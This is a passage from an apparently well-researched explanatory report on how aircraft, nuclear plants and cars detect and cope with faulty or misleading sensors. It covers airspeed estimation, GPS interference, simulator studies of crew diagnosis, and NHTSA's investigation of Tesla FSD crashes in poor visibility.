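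Other inputs matter less. Overstating the weight by 5 per cent raises the calculated speed by about 2.5 per cent. In a turn or a gust, the wing carries more than the aircraft's weight, so the computer has to correct for the load the accelerometers measure. Flaps and speedbrakes change the relation between angle of attack and lift. According to SmartCockpit's training quiz *Boeing 787 flight instruments*, the 787's calculated speed varies when the crew changes the configuration, manoeuvres or uses the speedbrakes.

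The equation can also be used in reverse, to calculate the lift coefficient from a known speed and then the angle of attack from the lift coefficient. This is one way to supply the third source of angle-of-attack data that EASA wanted for the 737 MAX, but the calculated angle would be wrong whenever the pitot speed was wrong.

### Residuals and the Kalman filter

Many navigation systems combine sensors with a Kalman filter, a method that repeatedly predicts a quantity, compares the prediction with a measurement and corrects it. The difference between measurement and prediction is the residual. One cycle for airspeed could go like this:

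1. **Predict.** The last estimate was 161 m/s, and the accelerometers show that the aircraft has since lost 1 m/s. The prediction is 160, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 m/s.
2. **Compare.** The pitot system reads 162, with a typical error of 2 m/s. The residual is +2.
3. **Weight.** The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 160.4. A more accurate pitot system would get more weight.
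4. **Reject.** Before using any reading, the filter checks the size of the residual. Its typical size is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 m/s. If the limit is three times that, the filter ignores any reading more than 6.7 m/s from the prediction.

If the pitot reading suddenly drops to 100, the residual is −60, which exceeds the limit, so the filter rejects the reading. Without the limit, that reading would pull the estimate down to 148. After a rejection, the filter relies on its predictions, and their errors grow until it gets a usable reading.

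Slow drift can escape this check. Suppose the filter takes one reading a second, and each pitot reading is 0.1 m/s further below the true speed than the last. The estimate follows the readings down, so the residual never exceeds about 0.5 m/s. After ten minutes the pitot speed is 60 m/s too low and the estimate is nearly as far off. The filter has rejected no readings, although the same error would have been obvious if it had appeared all at once.

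Averaging the residuals helps because they should average zero when there is no fault. A steady residual of 0.5 m/s would be detectable after about three minutes, by which time the pitot speed would be wrong by 18 m/s. But a drift a tenth as fast would take a hundred times as long to detect, and by then the error would be ten times as large.

An absolute check doesn't have this weakness. The lift equation estimates airspeed without using earlier estimates, so a drifting pitot tube cannot gradually shift the result. If the equation's typical error is about 5 m/s, a 15 m/s gap between its estimate and the pitot reading is suspicious, however slowly the gap developed.

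A filter can also estimate a sensor's error. *Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Wind Velocity Estimator for an Autonomous Robotic Airship* (2019) combines pitot and GPS readings to estimate both the wind and the pitot tube's calibration factor. When the airship turns, the wind keeps its direction but a pitot error turns with the vehicle, so the filter can separate them. The method requires a trustworthy GPS speed.

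Some newer estimators learn the relation between the sensors from recorded flights, and a later section covers how well learned systems detect faults.

### Backup speeds in service

The unreliable-airspeed procedure, which the crew of Air France 447 never called for, works like a lift calculation but uses a printed table. The table gives the right nose angle and engine power for each weight, altitude and flap setting. Gyroscopes measure nose angle and engine sensors measure power, so neither reading depends on the pitot tubes. Barthe (2007), writing in Airbus' *Safety First*, describes crews first setting a memorised angle and power, then using the table to level off and looking for the fault. Boeing's *767 Operations Manual* (1999) lists a mismatch between the indicated speed and the nose angle and thrust as evidence of unreliable airspeed.

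On 21 December 2015 a Jetstar Boeing 787 flew into ice crystals at 40,000 feet north of Australia. ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) describes how ice affected all three pitot systems for about 17 seconds. The 787 also calculates a speed from the angle of attack and inertial data, and the speed voted from the pitot systems fell well below it. The difference triggered an "airspeed unreliable" message and disconnected the autopilot. The crew set the nose angle and thrust from a table of expected speeds, then compared the displayed speeds with the table to find the most accurate.

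The calculated speed had exposed the fault, but the voted speed had twice dropped so low that the computers treated it as missing. This switched the flight controls to a mode without the autopilot or the protections against leaving the safe range of flight. The software did not allow a return to normal mode in the air, so the crew flew by hand and diverted to Darwin.

Boeing has since increased how long the speed must be missing before the controls change mode. It also limited how quickly the control column becomes lighter when the measured speed drops, because pilots could otherwise overcontrol an aircraft that is actually flying fast.

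Airbus's original backup speed display showed coloured bands instead of a number. An Airbus vice-president told FlightGlobal that the company developed it after cases on the A330 and A340 in which the aircraft could not isolate the faulty data. *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, a forum post that quotes an Airbus manual, tells crews below 25,000 feet to switch off all three air data units to display the bands. Above that altitude, crews were to leave one unit on and use the tables, so the procedure ruled out using the bands at 35,000 feet, where Air France 447 lost its speed readings.

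The newer "digital backup speed" works at all altitudes. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes how the aircraft calculates it from angle of attack, weight and load factor, and gives its accuracy as ±15 knots. In the worked example, that accuracy would require an angle of attack accurate to about half a degree. The article does not describe the tests behind the ±15-knot figure. The display puts a line through the last digit to show pilots that the number is approximate. Most pitot icing is temporary, and pilots can switch back to the normal speed when it recovers.

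The aircraft also uses this speed to check the three air data units, which changes what happens to the autopilot and autothrust:

| Air data still available | Original design | With the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Two units that agree | Both stay on | Both stay on |
| One unit | Both disconnect | Both stay on, without automatic landing |
| Digital backup speed only | Both disconnect | Both stay on with fewer modes, without automatic landing |
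| None | Both disconnect | With flaps and gear retracted, they hold height, heading and a moderate thrust |

In the last row, the limit on the automation's authority depends on the quality of the data. The automation does less as the data get worse, but the crew does not suddenly have to fly by hand. This probably makes crews safer, but the effect is hard to measure because losing all the air data is rare. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) lists 31 per cent for the A320 and 11 per cent for the A330 beside the upgrade, apparently the share of aircraft that have it.

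Some backups estimate airspeed without a vane. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a system that can also extract a speed from the engines, which are less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) describes a method for drones that estimates airspeed from the propeller's power and rotation rate. This works because the power a propeller needs at a given rotation rate depends on how fast air is flowing into it. The method learns the propeller's characteristics in flight from GPS speeds.

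### Satellite navigation: false positions in several systems

Interference with satellite navigation is now the most common test of these methods in ordinary service. Signals from GPS and similar systems are very weak when they arrive, and transmitters near war zones disrupt them. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the aircraft loses its satellite position, while spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a plausible but wrong position or time. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin revised in July, describes spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews may not notice it at once.

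A GPS receiver compares its satellites' signals with one another to detect a single bad satellite. Counterfeit signals that agree with each other can pass this check, just as a system can reject a working vane when two frozen ones agree. FAA (2015), a set of slides, describes the check as only partially effective against spoofing.

*GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), traces how a false GPS position can spread from the receiver to the flight management computer, the displays, the terrain warning system and the transponder that broadcasts the aircraft's position to others. Some of these systems compare GPS with other sensors, but their designers intended the comparisons to catch signal failures, and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Many functions use the GPS time and date without any check.

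A false position can also make the terrain warning system dangerous. The system looks up the ground ahead of the aircraft in a database, so it can issue a "pull up" warning for a mountain that is not ahead of the aircraft. EASA reports that some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. The aircraft gives "pull up" priority over its warnings about other traffic, so a crew following it could climb towards another aircraft.

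Pilots who cannot tell whether a terrain warning is real face the same dilemma as the British Airways 919 crew did with its stall warnings. FAA's *GPS Interference* notes that crews may be unable to identify or deselect the false signal, and that the spoken warnings can repeat and cannot be muted. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), a pilot says crews sometimes switch off the terrain function instead. A 2024 workgroup paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, found that terrain warning did not work correctly after spoofing even when GPS had returned, which makes it harder to know when to trust the warnings again.

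### How often it happens

The available counts measure different things, so each is most useful for tracking change over time. bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026) gives figures from Latvia's air navigation provider, and Hunt gives figures from Finland's transport agency. The airline association IATA gives its figures in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), and EASA (2026) gives a regional count for Europe on a web page it updates weekly.

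| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Cases of GPS interference | 1,276 in 2025 | 848 in January–October 2026 |
| Finland | Reports of GPS interference | 1,704 in 2025 | 421 in January–February 2026 |
| IATA | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 56.1 in 2024 | 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| EASA | Airspace regions mainly affected | – | 49 in the 30 days to 25 November 2026 |

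Latvia's total was 27.7 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, but still far above the 26 cases of 2022. Finland's monthly average rose from 142 in 2025 to about 210 in early 2026. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and reports are becoming a weaker measure because EASA now tells airlines that they need not report jamming that had no effect on safety. The number of reports could therefore fall even if the interference continued.

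Aircraft data avoid this problem. Boeing fitted monitoring software to 886 of its 777s and 787s, and Murphy reports symptoms on 90,532 of 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025, or about 30 per cent. Of the affected flights, 72 per cent lost GPS, 19 per cent had position errors and 9 per cent had errors in the date or time. About one in 18 of all the flights therefore had a position error. These aircraft are not a random sample, and their routes may cross affected regions more often than most. About 92 per cent of the affected flights recovered before landing, though IATA found that recovery often took more than 30 minutes.

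The interference continued in November 2026, and on 9 November it affected about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands for about twenty minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that seven of them, bound for Schiphol, told controllers about the problem and landed safely. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that broke off its approach to Kuopio and landed from another direction.

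Interference has also played a part in at least one fatal accident. An Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny in December 2024 and could not land there in fog. Russian air defence missiles then exploded near it, and the aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. Benoit Figuet, who tracks interference, told Hunt that the interference was not the primary cause but had prevented the landing. The US military was also jamming GPS in the area where a King Air crashed in New Mexico in May 2026, but the NTSB's preliminary report does not establish whether this contributed, according to *GNSS interference*, an article from the pilot-training company FlightSafety.

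### Finding the wrong source, and the advice to crews

Comparing measurements that rely on different physics can expose GPS spoofing, just as it can expose a blocked pitot tube. EASA lists an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed among the symptoms of spoofing. If the airspeed is 450 knots and GPS gives a ground speed of 700 knots, the aircraft would need an impossible tailwind of 250 knots. A pitot fault like the one on Air France 447 also produces an impossible wind, so the wind alone cannot show whether the pitot speed or the GPS speed is wrong. If a speed calculated from lift agrees with the pitot speed, the GPS speed is probably wrong.

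EASA analysts run a similar check from the ground, flagging any two positions broadcast by an aircraft if travelling between them would require a physically impossible speed. A false position that moves slowly away from the true one would pass this test. It could also shift a position estimate that combines GPS with inertial sensors, as a drifting pitot tube shifts a filter's estimate. EASA lists deviations in these combined positions as another symptom of spoofing.

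The July bulletin advises crews in affected areas to check their position against ground-based beacons and compare the GPS time with other clocks. IATA adds that crews should confirm their position with air traffic control before they start troubleshooting. EASA asks countries to keep the beacons running and asks airlines to train crews and use standard phrases for reporting interference. The advice is not mandatory, because EASA does not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify an order. Latvia's aviation authority also says that safety is not at risk. No airliner is known to have crashed through spoofing alone, but the uncoordinated climbs show that the safety margin is smaller than usual.

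A cross-check works only if the second source is independent of the first. In 2015 slides, the FAA warned that operators might not know all the ways their aircraft depended on GPS, and gave simulated beacon readings as an example. These readings look as if they come from a radio receiver but are derived from GPS, so a pilot who uses them to check GPS is comparing GPS with itself. EASA now tells airlines to check, before flying into an affected area, that any system standing in for a broken one does not rely on satellite navigation.

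Better equipment will take years. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) says that individual technical fixes for every aircraft type are not possible in the short term. It aims to contain the threat for at least three years with procedures, including a common response to false terrain warnings. Manufacturers are working on receivers that use more signals, authenticated signals that are harder to counterfeit, and antennas that resist interference. Murphy expects aircraft to need other sources of position and time even with these improvements, because there is a limit to how robust satellite navigation can be.

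## Simulator experiments: how people diagnose conflicting instruments

Cross-checks and backup speeds reduce how often a crew must work out which instrument is wrong. When these measures fail, most of the systems described so far leave the diagnosis to a person, on the assumption that the person can make it. Researchers can test that assumption in simulators by giving many crews the same fault and controlling what each crew sees.

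### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job makes the human part harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, leaving the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people's attention lapses when almost nothing happens, and the skills they need to take over fade without practice. They also usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. A good automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a failure until it no longer can, as the autopilot at Amsterdam did by raising the nose while the speed fell. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

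Experiments support her point about watching. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did several flight-like tasks while an automatic system looked for engine faults and missed some of them. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing.

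The evidence on fading skills is more mixed. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the skills that are important when sensors fail: keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse.

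Airline policy can add to the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation reported findings from Kathy Abbott, a human factors specialist at the FAA, that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation, partly because they read their airlines' preference for automated flight as a lack of trust in pilots.

### Reactor crews without radiation readings

In autumn 2006, 14 crews came to the Halden research simulator in Norway, which reproduces a complete French pressurised-water reactor. Each crew had three licensed operators, all from the same plant. The NRC supported the work mainly to check methods of predicting human error, so the experimenters made some scenarios difficult. Every crew faced a plain and a masked version of the same fault, a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets reactor water leak into the steam.

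In the plain version, radiation alarms went off almost immediately. Under the emergency procedure, operators switch to the tube-rupture instructions if they find radiation in the steam, and all 14 crews did so. In the masked version, a steam pipe broke at almost the same time as the tube. Valves in the steam lines closed automatically, and the experimenters disabled the remaining radiation readings. The best evidence left was the rising water level in the damaged steam generator.

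The NRC measured how long each crew took to identify and isolate the damaged generator:

| | Plain version | Masked version |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest crew | 10 min 23 s | 19 min 59 s |
| Average | 16 min 10 s | 26 min 54 s |
| Slowest crew | 21 min 52 s | 45 min 27 s |
| Time limit | 20 min | 25 min |
| Crews that failed to meet it | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The slowest crew in the plain version does not count as a failure, because it had correctly started with a new procedure for small leaks.

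All 14 crews took longer in the masked version. If the two versions had been equally hard, the chance of that would be about 1 in 16,000. Under the 20-minute limit, 13 of the 14 crews would have been too slow. The missing radiation readings probably do not explain the whole delay, because the broken pipe also gave the crews more to deal with.

All 14 crews eventually found the leak, most of them by interpreting the water level rather than by following a step in the procedure. Many operators noticed early that the level in one steam generator was diverging from the others, but they treated the absence of radiation as evidence against a rupture. Most did not seem to realise that the closed valves kept radioactive steam away from the monitors. A low reading could mean either that there was no leak or that the steam was not reaching the monitor. The silence of the stall warning on Air France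 447 was ambiguous in the same way.

The fastest crew shut off all feedwater to the steam generator to test whether feedwater, rather than a tube rupture, was raising its level. One of the slowest crews apparently ruled out a rupture twice because it saw no sign of radiation. Another spent ten minutes on a single procedure step under a hesitant supervisor. These crews train for tube ruptures twice a year, but they had not practised this combination of faults.

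### A valve that looked closed

Later in the masked version, the crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure. When they tried to close it, the experimenters kept it slightly open, so that it leaked at about 6 per cent of full flow. For seven crews the position indicator correctly showed the valve open, and for the other seven it falsely showed the valve closed. Crews had five minutes to order the backup block valve shut.

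All seven crews with the correct indicator closed the block valve within the time limit, taking between 13 seconds and three minutes. None of the seven crews with the false indicator met the limit. One missed it by 53 seconds, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never closed the valve. If the groups were random and the indicator had made no difference, the chance that all seven successful crews would be in the group with the correct indicator would be 1 in 3,432.

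The crews with the false indicator had few other clues. Emergency pumps were replacing the lost water, so the pressure was steady or rising when the procedure told most of them to check it. The drain tank's alarm, which always sounds when crews use the valve, had already cleared. The result is stronger evidence about the harm a believable false reading can do than about the operators' skill. Unlike the lamp at Three Mile Island, this indicator used a sensor that measured the valve's position, but the sensor failed. A flow detector downstream of the valve would have given independent evidence of whether it was open.

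Two of the three crews that never closed the block valve still recognised that the reactor was losing water and prepared to switch to a suitable procedure. The third never understood that it had a problem with the valve.

### Emergencies that the procedures did not fit

Symptom-based procedures are meant to spare crews from diagnosing the fault first. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied how crews perform when the procedures do not cover the situation. They filmed up to 11 crews at each of two plants' training simulators, in two emergencies per plant, and analysed 38 runs.

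In one simulated emergency, reactor water leaked into a low-pressure cooling system. One plant's procedure required crews to find and isolate the leak but gave no instructions for doing so. The other plant had a relevant procedure, but crews could not always reach it by following the steps. Most crews used system diagrams and alarm printouts to work out where the leak was.

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their feedwater while a relief valve leaked. The crews were deliberately cooling the reactor at the time, which lowers the pressure and the level in the pressuriser, so the leak's effects at first looked like a result of their own actions. Later the level rose while the pressure kept falling. Cooling could not explain this combination, which had misled operators at Three Mile Island. In the version with eight usable runs, three crews explicitly attributed the early drop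 to cooling. All eight later noticed the rising level, and seven concluded that a steam bubble had formed in the reactor vessel. The eighth gave no sign of having done so, although the vessel's water level reading had fallen to 76 per cent.

About 10 per cent of the crews in each scenario struggled to find the source of the problem. In one of these crews, an operator noticed that a drain tank had burst, but the supervisor never heard about it. The supervisor also knew that one set of cooling equipment was out of service and wrongly assumed this meant someone had isolated it.

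Other crews did better than they would have by following their instructions. One crew reached a step that, through a wording error, sent crews with *normal* radiation readings to the tube-rupture procedure. The supervisor noticed the error and did not follow the step.

Feary and Roth argue that designers too often treat people as the weak link, although people can adapt to combinations of faults that nobody foresaw. The reactor experiments support this view when crews have enough time. The Halden crews took about 11 minutes longer when a key reading was missing, but all of them eventually succeeded. By contrast, Boeing's original analysis of MCAS assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

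### Pilots who do not expect a failure

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on an aerodynamic stall, an engine failure on take-off and a low-level wind shear (a sudden change in the wind near the ground). Each pilot faced these events both in the predictable form that airlines use in training and without warning. The pilots responded correctly and consistently when they knew what was coming, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when they did not. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, which summarises the experiment, reports that the pilots also took longer to respond to the surprise versions.

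Routine training therefore gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising that they need to respond, which is usually the harder part in a sensor failure.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 airline pilots on recovering from a simulated stall, once when they expected it and once by surprise. They followed the recovery procedure less closely when surprised. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) describes a real unexpected stall in 2009, when the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic system designed to lower the nose.

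Letting pilots experience how a stall develops may help them recognise one. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought on the stall themselves with pilots who had to recover at once from a paused simulation. In a later surprise test, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall better, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence for this training is promising but inconclusive.

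A pilot's own sense of balance can also contradict a working instrument. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020) asked 18 airline pilots to level the wings using only the artificial horizon, the display that shows how far the aircraft is tilted. Before the display appeared, the simulator sometimes rolled the pilots in the opposite direction to the tilt the display would show. The pilots made errors in 19 per cent of these runs, compared with 7 per cent of runs with no misleading motion. On their first exposure, seven of the 18 made an error. Errors became less common with repetition, and flying experience made no significant difference.

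An instrument that has obviously failed can still take up a pilot's attention. The eye-tracking study *Research on Flight Training Optimization with Instrument Failure* (2025) found that pilots still glanced at the main attitude display when it was not working. The study's two groups differed in how long those glances lasted and how often they checked the airspeed. A frozen or wrong display is harder to deal with, because the pilot first has to realise that it has failed.

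### How reliable an aid must be

A warning system or diagnostic aid can make a fault easier to recognise if people trust it the right amount. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 20 studies and found that people generally did better with an aid than without one if it was right at least 70 per cent of the time, and worse below that. Reliability mattered most when people were busy, probably because they relied on the aid to save attention for other tasks.

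The 70 per cent threshold does not carry over directly to rare faults. In the earlier worked example, a monitor was right 99 per cent of the time, yet only 9 per cent of its alarms were true because degraded sensors were rare. Faults are usually frequent in laboratory studies because researchers need enough of them to measure.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) told students that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms they would hear were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly that share of the alarms. If the pattern held when only 9 per cent of alarms were true, people would ignore about ten in every eleven, including real ones.

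Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared aids that gave too many false alarms with aids that missed too many faults. The 32 students did worse overall with the false alarms, which made them less willing to act on an alarm and less willing to trust the aid when it was silent.

Professionals do not always behave this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five US air traffic control centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. Nearly half were false, but they found no evidence that controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the warning came. They could see the aircraft on radar and judge for themselves, which may be why they coped better than the students.

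People can also trust an aid too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, separate errors of omission, when people fail to act because the automation did not alert them, from errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested for errors of commission by giving airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered other signs of fire that were never there.

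### Drivers taking over from automation

Carmakers face the same problem, but their customers have no professional training. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take control. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet, or looking at something else, and quicker if they had already practised a takeover or the situation was urgent.

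Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers that were not urgent. Their 26 drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to take control of a simulated car. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and nearly 800 in 26. A designer who plans for the average driver would leave many drivers without enough time.

A fast takeover is also weak evidence that a driver understands the situation. Takeover time usually ends when the driver steers or brakes, which can happen before they know what went wrong. In these experiments the car signals the driver to take over, but a car with a misleading sensor may not detect that anything is wrong. At Amsterdam the autothrottle never signaled the crew to take over.

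### Showing evidence, instructions or confidence

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two displays in simulated icing, one showing where the ice was and the other showing what to do about it. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they require opposite recoveries, so pilots have little time to resolve an ambiguous input. The 27 pilots handled the icing better with accurate information of either kind. When the information was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, and wrong instructions did more harm than wrong locations.

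*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which thirty instructor pilots used an icing aid that was sometimes wrong. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw its confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong first response.

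*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive User Interfaces* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) found a similar benefit among 59 drivers in a simulated car that was driving itself through snow. One group saw a continuous display of the car's estimated ability to keep driving itself. These drivers trusted the car less and took over faster when necessary, yet they also spent more time looking away from the road. The display apparently helped them judge when it was safe to do so. This benefit depends on the estimate falling when the car's sensors degrade. If the estimate stayed high, the display would encourage drivers to look away when they most needed to watch the road.

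Raw readings can help people with faults that nobody foresaw, especially if the display also shows how the readings should relate to one another. *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) compared such displays with conventional ones, using licensed operators in a full reactor simulator. The new displays improved operators' understanding in events that the procedures did not cover, but helped little when operators had a good procedure to follow.

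None of these experiments tested a plain "sensors disagree" message like the one on the 737 MAX. The icing results suggest that crews who get such a message would also benefit from seeing the evidence for each possibility.

### What simulators leave out

People in a simulator expect something to go wrong. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) used sudden or loud events to startle pilots and hard-to-explain events to surprise them. The researchers included more of the surprising events because they expected to have trouble surprising enough pilots. A crew that has flown uneventfully for years is less prepared, so simulators probably overstate how quickly people recognise a fault.

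Other differences work in the opposite direction. The Halden crews used screens instead of their usual panels, after only about eight hours of training on the screens, and the experimenters chose faults likely to cause trouble. The failure rate of one half in the masked version therefore doesn't estimate how often crews in a real plant would fail. The absence of danger could raise or lower the failure rate, since fear can sharpen attention or narrow it.

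Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the failure rates themselves, but most of the samples are small. All seven Halden crews with a correct valve indicator succeeded, but at the 95 per cent confidence level the true failure rate could still be as high as 35 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 crews with no failures, far more than any simulator programme could recruit.

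Regulators therefore rely heavily on other kinds of evidence. The NRC says much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and from operating experience, with only a limited amount from nuclear experiments. It has approved the use of simpler, generic simulators to collect more experimental data.

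## Road records: driving systems with blinded or confused sensors

Drivers on public roads usually do not expect trouble, unlike pilots in a simulator. Millions of cars now drive with learned perception, in which a neural network trained on recorded examples uses sensor data to locate lanes, vehicles and people. A computer can compare a pitot tube's reading with another number, but learned perception produces an interpretation, such as "bicycle, 40 metres ahead", which can be wrong even when every sensor works as intended.

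Road records are also thinner than aviation's. Manufacturers hold most of the data, and investigators reconstruct few crashes in detail. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that, in the main US investigation of blinded cameras, nearly all of the 55 documents on the regulator's page were either redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction. Most of what the public knows about that case comes from the regulator's summaries and letters.

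### Tesla's move to cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes along a route, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Until 2021, Tesla's cars combined cameras with a forward-facing radar. In May 2021, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without the radar in North America, and Electrek reported that the company limited some driver-assistance features at first.

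Consumer Reports quickly withdrew its top recommendation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to do the same (Krisher, Associated Press, 2021). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, stopped listing the cars as having automatic emergency braking and three other safety features. Both rating bodies restored their endorsements that summer after testing the camera-only cars.

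Tesla also stopped using radars it had already installed. Its service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* explains that 2021–2022 Model S cars switched to camera data with a 2022 software version, and tells technicians to unplug the sensor.

When it moved to cameras, Tesla introduced software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This runtime monitor has no second kind of sensor to check against, so it presumably has to use the camera images themselves to determine whether they are good enough.

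### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened an investigation after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
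| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the detection software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 12 August 2026 | Tesla's answers fall due |
| 23 September 2026 | Extended deadline for eight of the answers |

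By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, reports that in these crashes the software either did not detect that glare or dust had impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's files included records of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar detects vehicles ahead well, although NHTSA has not concluded that it would have prevented any of the crashes.

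Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its software update might have affected three of them if it had been installed. This is a weak claim, because the update could have affected a crash without preventing it, and by the same analysis the other six would have happened as they did. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated software, and is examining six more recent incidents. In March it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

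Nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which opened a separate audit, concerns numerous other Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla also blacks out the narrative and the software version in its federal crash reports, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, so outsiders cannot tell which version of FSD was in use.

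### A quieter alert and a document about radar

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks what led to the change and whether anyone had tested its effect on drivers. The agency thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene or that the cameras were impaired. Drivers in simulators were often slow to take over even when the car signalled them to, and a silent message does not prompt a driver who has looked away to look back.

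Tesla has not publicly explained the change. One possible reason is that the alert came up too often. The letter also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, including any trade-off Tesla observed between false alarms and missed detections.

Tesla had good reason to want fewer false alarms. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of "phantom braking", in which cars with cruise control engaged slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour for no visible reason, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers of about 25,900 of the 695,000 cars had complained. Some of Tesla's data correlated with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Complaints fell sharply after software updates in early 2022, to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found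 no collisions and took no action.

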